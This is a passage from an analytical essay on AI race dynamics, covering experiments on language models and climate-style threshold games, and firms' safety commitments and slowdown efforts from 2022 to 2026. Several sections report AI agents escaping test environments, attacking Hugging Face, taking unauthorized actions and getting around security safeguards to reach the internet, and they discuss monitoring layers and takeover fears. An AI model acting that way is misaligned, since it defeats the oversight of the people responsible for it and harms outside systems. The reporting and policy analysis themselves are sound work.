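### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, put seven language models through the same race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). The models ranged from small, cheap ones such as GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 5. The team compared the models with the human results but did not treat them as replacements for people. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models.

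GPT-5.4-nano looks almost human by that measure, but the averages don't show how differently the games went. The researchers sorted 760 individual records of play into groups of similar sequences and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed two, and more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none. Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk far more sharply than people did, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

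Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of its moves, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Some formal models predict that risk rises steadily with the number of competitors, but neither language model showed this pattern. The experiment is a poor test of that prediction, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each figure comes from only 30 races.

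It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different and much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. Describing a company's executive as risk-loving instead of risk-averse raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated AI race between language models may therefore be better evidence of how the choice of model and the wording of the prompt affect play than of what executives or ministers would do.

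### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Scott Barrett, whose theory of treaties appeared in the previous section, has also run experiments on shared disasters. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg divided 400 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, a catastrophe cost each member about €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged to buy a certain number of chips, but neither was binding. The instructions didn't mention the climate, so the results may apply to other shared dangers.

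Half of the groups knew they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200, and it was determined by spinning a wheel after they had bought their chips. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the catastrophe, while none of the other 20 did. In some groups the size of the loss was also uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, but this made no significant difference.

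The reason is that uncertainty about the threshold weakens each student's incentive to buy chips. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the total for €6 and avoid a loss of €15, so nobody gains by cheating as long as the others do their part. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also receives the €0.05 that every chip pays, but the chip costs €1 once the cheap ones have gone. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Buying all 200 chips would leave each student with €30, compared with €16 if nobody bought any, but each would rather leave the expensive chips to the others.

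In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation should succeed if the uncertainty is below a certain level and fail above it. With these payoffs, that level is a possible range about 16 chips wide, because one more expensive chip is then worth exactly its price. The success rates in this table are as reported by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, and the middle column follows from the payoffs.

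| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before its developers lose control of it, and no estimate is nearly as precise as the information that helped these students. The experiments suggest that fear of a shared disaster would not be enough to sustain an agreement, even if every government accepted that the danger was real. Better evidence about how bad the disaster would be might not help much. Evidence about where the danger begins could help more, but only if it was very precise.

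Promises also became less reliable when the threshold was unknown. In the 2012 experiment, 98% of the students who knew the threshold bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Those who didn't know it proposed higher targets for the group, pledged about 16 chips each and bought about 8. Signatories to an ambitious declaration about AI could likewise do less than they pledged.

Later experiments are somewhat more encouraging. Hurlstone and colleagues had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds, so players could see whether the others were keeping their word. With a known threshold of $120, 90% of groups contributed enough. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and 70% of them reached $120. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement was not statistically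 significant. A vaguer warning had little effect.

The amount of restraint required also matters. In a larger experiment with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell's *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* compared a threshold that required half of the players' money with one that required three quarters. With the lower threshold, the success rate was 100% when players knew the threshold and 80% when they knew only the range around it. With the higher threshold, the rates were 64% and 28%. A modest AI agreement might therefore succeed under uncertainty that would cause a general slowdown to fail. In the same experiment, the pledges players made halfway through predicted their final contributions, while their opening pledges did not, which supports having governments renew their commitments as evidence comes in.

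A rule can also set a sharp limit where no natural one exists. For example, a compute threshold applies a rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Even if no one believes that disaster begins exactly at the threshold, a known penalty for crossing it lets each government or company compare that penalty with what it would gain. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for the climate and suggest restricting trade with countries that stay out of a treaty, so that each country is better off joining as long as the others join.

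These games do not model a race, because all the players are equally strong and nobody wins a prize for getting closest to the danger. A company that expects to dominate the market by training the next model has a stronger reason to defect than a student who wants to keep a few euros.

### What punishment costs

The standard experiment on penalties is the public goods game. For example, four players can each put money into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among them. Every euro contributed earns the group €1.60 but returns only €0.40 to the contributor, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Some versions then let players pay to reduce one another's earnings. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily, even though punishing cost them money and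 brought them no material benefit. Punishment was heavier the further a player's contribution fell below the group's standard.

Whether punishment leaves the group better off depends on the circumstances. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran games with 7,100 people under 360 sets of conditions, comparing pairs of games that differed only in whether players could punish. In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered the groups' overall earnings by 11%, on a scale from no cooperation to full cooperation, because both the punisher and the punished lost money. The second wave, with new conditions, showed a smaller average loss of 5.5%, just short of statistical significance, with effects ranging from a 44% loss to a 29% gain depending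 on the conditions. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether players could communicate.

Punishment in these games resembles sanctions between governments more than a regulator's fine on a company. A country that stops selling chips to a rival, for instance, also loses the sales, whereas a fine moves money to the treasury without destroying it. The loss of earnings in the games may also be a poor guide to AI, where a modest increase in compliance could be very valuable if it prevented a catastrophe. Penalties have an advantage when the threshold for disaster is unknown, because they can depend on what a company does. But players in these games could see whom to punish, and Hinton doubted that this would be possible with secret AI work.

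Public criticism is easier to use than punishment, but its effect may not last. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions rose over all 40 rounds when players could impose costly punishment. When players could only express disapproval publicly, contributions rose for a while and then declined. A voluntary commitment that relies on bad publicity could weaken in the same way.

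### Role-playing exercises

Role-playing exercises include much of what the laboratory games leave out, such as governments, diplomacy and unexpected crises. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, a game dating from 2018 in which teams play governments and technology companies as AI advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games held over four years. It reports that players repeatedly reached international agreements but then had trouble making them robust.

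The evidence comes from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. These are a reasonable way to collect impressions of what tends to happen, but they don't reliably show how often players reached or kept agreements. The facilitators also had a stake in the game they were describing. All of these games predate the events of 2025 and 2026, so they can't show how players would respond to the present balance between companies or between the United States and China.

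The game's design is another problem. One of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so players would be expected to come away thinking that races are dangerous. People who spend a day playing it are probably more interested in those risks than the average minister or chief executive, and they lose nothing if their country or company falls behind in the game. The same caution applies to *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. If designers build their expectations into an exercise and then use the results to write a forecast, the forecast is not independent evidence for those expectations.

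Such exercises are more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed agreement. A team that looks for a way around a draft treaty may find a loophole that its drafters missed, and the loophole exists regardless of who is on the team. Estimating how often companies or governments would use it requires evidence of how they have behaved.

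## How firms behaved under competition, 2022 to mid-2026

The contest between Google and Microsoft that worried Hinton is the best-documented case of one AI company hurrying because of another. Journalists later published parts of both companies' internal discussions, which help show how much competition changed their decisions.

### Bing and Bard

Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but offered the public only limited demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that the company was moving "more conservatively than a small startup" because wrong answers could damage its reputation. Later in December, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January, the newspaper described an internal presentation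 in which Google planned to review AI products faster and proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing them.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft unveiled a version of Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". When Bloomberg asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the remark in 2024, he replied that a company can go wrong by playing to someone else's dance music.

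Both chatbots made mistakes from the start. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bing's demonstration included wrong financial figures, which attracted less attention at first. Within days, users published conversations in which Bing insulted or threatened them. It told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns.

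Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023. Staff had complained that Bard constantly gave false information, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gizmodo's *After Quitting Google, 'Godfather of AI' Is Now Warning of Its Dangers*. The New York Times reported that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch and that their director, Jen Gennai, had altered their risk assessment. Gennai told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. The Times article also quoted an email from Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, who called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later.

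The internal documents show that within weeks of ChatGPT's release Google planned to accept more risk, and that at least one senior person at Microsoft put speed first. It is reasonable to infer that Google would have kept its chatbot back for much longer without this competition, since it had already done so for more than a year. People dispute whether Gennai overruled a sound warning or corrected a poor one.

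Hinton's account is also slightly off, because Google's alarm began with ChatGPT, about two months before Microsoft launched the new Bing. OpenAI, the startup that set off the race, had much less to lose from an embarrassing product, although Microsoft was financing it. A rule that covered only the largest technology companies might have missed it. The threat to Google also proved much smaller than the company feared, at least in search, where Bing's market share hardly moved over the following year.

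### Shorter tests and late reports

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. Employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company presented GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that competition influenced the date.

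The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI attributed the change partly to more efficient, automated tests. A few days later, it published a new safety framework that relied on automated testing supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to The Decoder.

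A week of automated testing may cover more than a month of work by hand, so the shorter testing times in these reports don't by themselves show that the tests got worse. But some problems take time to find however many tests a company runs, as in the GPT-4 tester's case.

Safety reports have also come late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. It defended the delay by citing the model's experimental status. Critics found little in the card about dangerous capabilities, and Google added more at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Musk's company,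 then called xAI, released Grok 4 without a report that July and published one the following month.

Google may have completed its checks before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it published the report late, so outsiders could not judge those checks while people were already using the model. Waiting three weeks for the report would also have set Google back much less than a long pause in training. Companies broke this promise even though it was fairly easy to keep, which suggests that they would find it harder to keep one that set them back more.

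### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment had an exception from the beginning. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

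OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met, and under the framework its leadership can reject its safety advisers' recommendations.

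In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, under the new policy the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

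Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, is less direct. Anthropic's promises in it depend on where the company stands relative to its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All competitors at the same level can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
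| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. The last row describes the race to the bottom, where the policy leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if competitors are careful or far behind. Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had.

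Competition was not the only reason for the change. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thinks the highest security standards are not currently achievable. They conclude that it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

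Promises of this kind are not necessarily a bad sign for regulation. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces itself as long as it sees the other doing the same, and Anthropic's second promise works similarly. However, Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information about competitors it needs to tell which situation it is in. An international inspector who could confirm that every frontier developer had strong safeguards would give Anthropic the evidence its policy requires, and would make it harder for the company to say that it did not know what its competitors were doing.

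### What audits of the promises found

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and reporting on their risks. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators and checked all 16 companies against each one. A company scored a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

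The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. They averaged 17% there, and 11 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them.

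This pattern would make sense if companies keep the promises that help them sell products and neglect the others. But companies have good reason not to describe their defenses against theft, and they had not promised to publish most of the information that Wang and colleagues looked for. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have acted. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies had full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either. The audit also has no earlier measurement for comparison, so it can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did.

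At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it within those limits. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not specify the capability level at which the company would pause, which makes the central promise of Seoul very hard to check.

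The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Its July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators. It uses evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. This table compares the results with the White House scores.

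| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | did not sign | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | did not sign | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | did not sign | D | F (0.65) |
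| DeepSeek | did not sign | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | did not sign | not graded | F (0.33) |

No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans and research for preventing AI from escaping human control. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits, and that some cited competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, but had published no safety framework two years later.

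The Future of Life Institute's grades call for some caution. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on the subject. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The graders chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower one and one received a higher one, but the July edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the change. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use. The finding about the pause pledges is stronger than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a policy.

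### Companies that held back

Companies have also given up time and money for safety. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Anthropic had a version of its chatbot, Claude, which it used for safety research instead of releasing. It offered Claude more widely from March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic was willing to wait while it thought it was ahead but stopped once its lead had shrunk, and its current policy makes the same distinction.

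In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and could write programs to exploit them. In June it released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it within days on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model. Anthropic remained one of the three leading developers despite the delay. It had earlier lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model.

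OpenAI also paused some of its work. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, at which a model can attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. It suspended work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent organizations to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also halted one kind of training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run of that kind, The Free Press Journal reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* connects the new safeguards to both Astra and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The company has since released Astra to the public.

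Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November, by which time the companies were also trying to slow down together.

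Competition does not force companies to develop AI as fast as they can all the time. But the summer's training pauses lasted only weeks, covered only part of the companies' work and came after their models had attacked real systems. Pausing also protected the companies from lawsuits, further embarrassment and government intervention. A company might be much less willing to stop for a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. The two companies paused at about the same time, so neither had to fall far behind the other, and nobody knows how long either would have paused alone.

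### Do careful companies win?

Amodei argues that the race to the top works through customers and the media as well as recruits. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. He thinks the effect is strongest when the careful company leads, but concedes that a careful leader also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission.

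The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence for his argument. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and legislators later drew on these frameworks when they required companies to publish safety plans. Anthropic had hoped this would happen. But imitation doesn't fully explain the spread, since governments asked for such frameworks at the Seoul summit.

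Weaker terms can spread in the same way. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception it can use when competitors are careless, and OpenAI published its own six months later. This doesn't prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, but a company that others imitate can also make weaker commitments respectable. The new policy also favors cheap improvements, because Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguard only if the cost is similar. Such copying could spread a good filter against dangerous requests through the industry fairly quickly, but it would do much less to spread a six-month delay, which is expensive for every company that copies it.

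It is also unclear how much customers care about safety. The companies with the best safety grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also have the strongest models. Caution may have helped them succeed, but successful companies can also afford larger safety teams and get more attention from journalists and governments when something goes wrong. Bard's mistake in February 2023 suggests that investors punish visible faults, although some may have been reacting to the impression that Google had fallen behind.

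### How much competition explains

Companies that break promises have an interest in blaming their competitors, so their explanations are weak evidence of why they broke them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists corporate indifference separately from race dynamics as something that makes AI more dangerous. An indifferent company accepts known risks for profit, and it might do so even without a close competitor. From outside, its behavior would look much like that of a careful company under competitive pressure.

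Differences between companies show that competition can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic and xAI compete in the same market, yet in July Anthropic's grade was 2.66 and xAI's was 0.65, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Given Musk's wealth, lack of money is an unlikely reason. The beliefs of the people in charge probably matter more. The White House audit shows a similar spread. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself may have had little effect, because the six include some of the richest companies in the world, and companies that already cared about safety were more likely to join.

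Politics changed over the same period. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic blamed its 2026 retreat partly on the lack of agreement about federal regulation. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models. Fear of losing contracts to a competitor could explain this, but so could pressure from the US government or a change in the firms' views on national defense.

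Comparing the same company before and after a sudden outside event gives better evidence, because its owners, wealth and leaders stay largely the same. The closest example is Google before and after the release of ChatGPT. Google did not choose the date, and its leaders had just defended a cautious approach, but within weeks they were planning to accept more risk. This is only one case, and Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, but competition explains the timing better than indifference to safety does. A rule on pre-release testing that applied to every company would probably have changed what Google did that winter, because Google had been willing to wait until a competitor released a chatbot. For a company that neglects safety whatever its competitors do, the rule's effect would depend almost entirely on inspections and penalties.

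## The firms' attempt to slow down together in autumn 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. No rival had given it that assurance, so the promise did not yet require Anthropic to do anything. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed training their most powerful models, and leaders of the four biggest American developers had endorsed a slower pace. Four consumers had also sued those four companies, alleging that they had agreed to it. These events are the closest thing so far to a direct test of voluntary restraint. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, tens of thousands of people signed its letter but no company paused.

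### Four endorsements in nine hours

Employees of all the major AI companies signed the July statement on international coordination, seeking a mechanism that could slow AI development, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment the same month, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments.

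On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 150 million views. According to The Business Times, Altman told OpenAI's staff the same week that the company might slow down, perhaps with other developers, though some of them might refuse.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, 12 September, proposing a plan with three steps. First, each frontier developer would host embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could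 take only the first step alone, and Amodei immediately committed the company to it.

He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, if it were more capable and no better behaved, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He thinks current models give safety researchers plenty to work on.

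Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to control the pace of frontier AI development, and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Musk's support was the most surprising because he had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown. But none of the three named a speed, a date or a limit. That night David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, or an "election-season psyop".

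Two days later, Altman wrote that pacing meant going slower than OpenAI otherwise could, because safety measures have real costs. He also said that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before large runs of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. In remarks reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said the older safety frameworks mostly dealt with releasing finished models. Preparing a safety case before training is a useful change if OpenAI keeps doing so, since the July attack came from models still being tested.

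### The White House accord

Trump rejected a slowdown. He dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax" and attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts in several social media posts, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. On 29 September he brought the companies' leaders to the White House to sign a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from "super intelligence", the term he ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

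Leaders of six companies signed alongside Trump, according to Infosecurity Magazine: Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI (now SpaceXAI), Zuckerberg for Meta, Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not sign, although he had publicly welcomed "deliberate pacing" earlier that month.

The companies promised four layers of control. They would monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent board committee would receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixed any problems. Monitoring models during training is an improvement on checking them only at release.

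The accord's outside check is weaker than it sounds. As quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", so a company that intended very little could pass. Each company also picks its own auditor, since the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord carries no penalties, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The internal teams described in the accord can help only if the people in charge listen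 to them.

The signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they accepted that governments might later turn the measures into law. But they did not agree to limit the speed of AI development, even though leaders of four of the companies had reached an agreement about speed two weeks earlier. Trump's opposition is the simplest explanation. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

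### Delays and releases

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused some frontier training in August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost". Brockman also said that OpenAI had stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

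Anthropic said its delay had no such trigger. It postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It also held back one frontier model from full internal use, and it paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse.

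Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers don't slow down, a six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size. But Anthropic had held back Mythos for nearly three times as long, from February to June.

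The companies kept releasing products throughout. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI presented several new products, including a personal assistant, on the day of the accord, and later released Astra, the model whose development it had partly suspended in August. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have delayed training, although leaders at Google and SpaceXAI also endorsed pacing.

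These releases show that the restraint had not yet hurt the companies much in the market. They don't prove that the delays were a sham, because a model finished in September reflects training that began well before anybody promised to slow down, and a postponed training run affects what customers can buy only months later.

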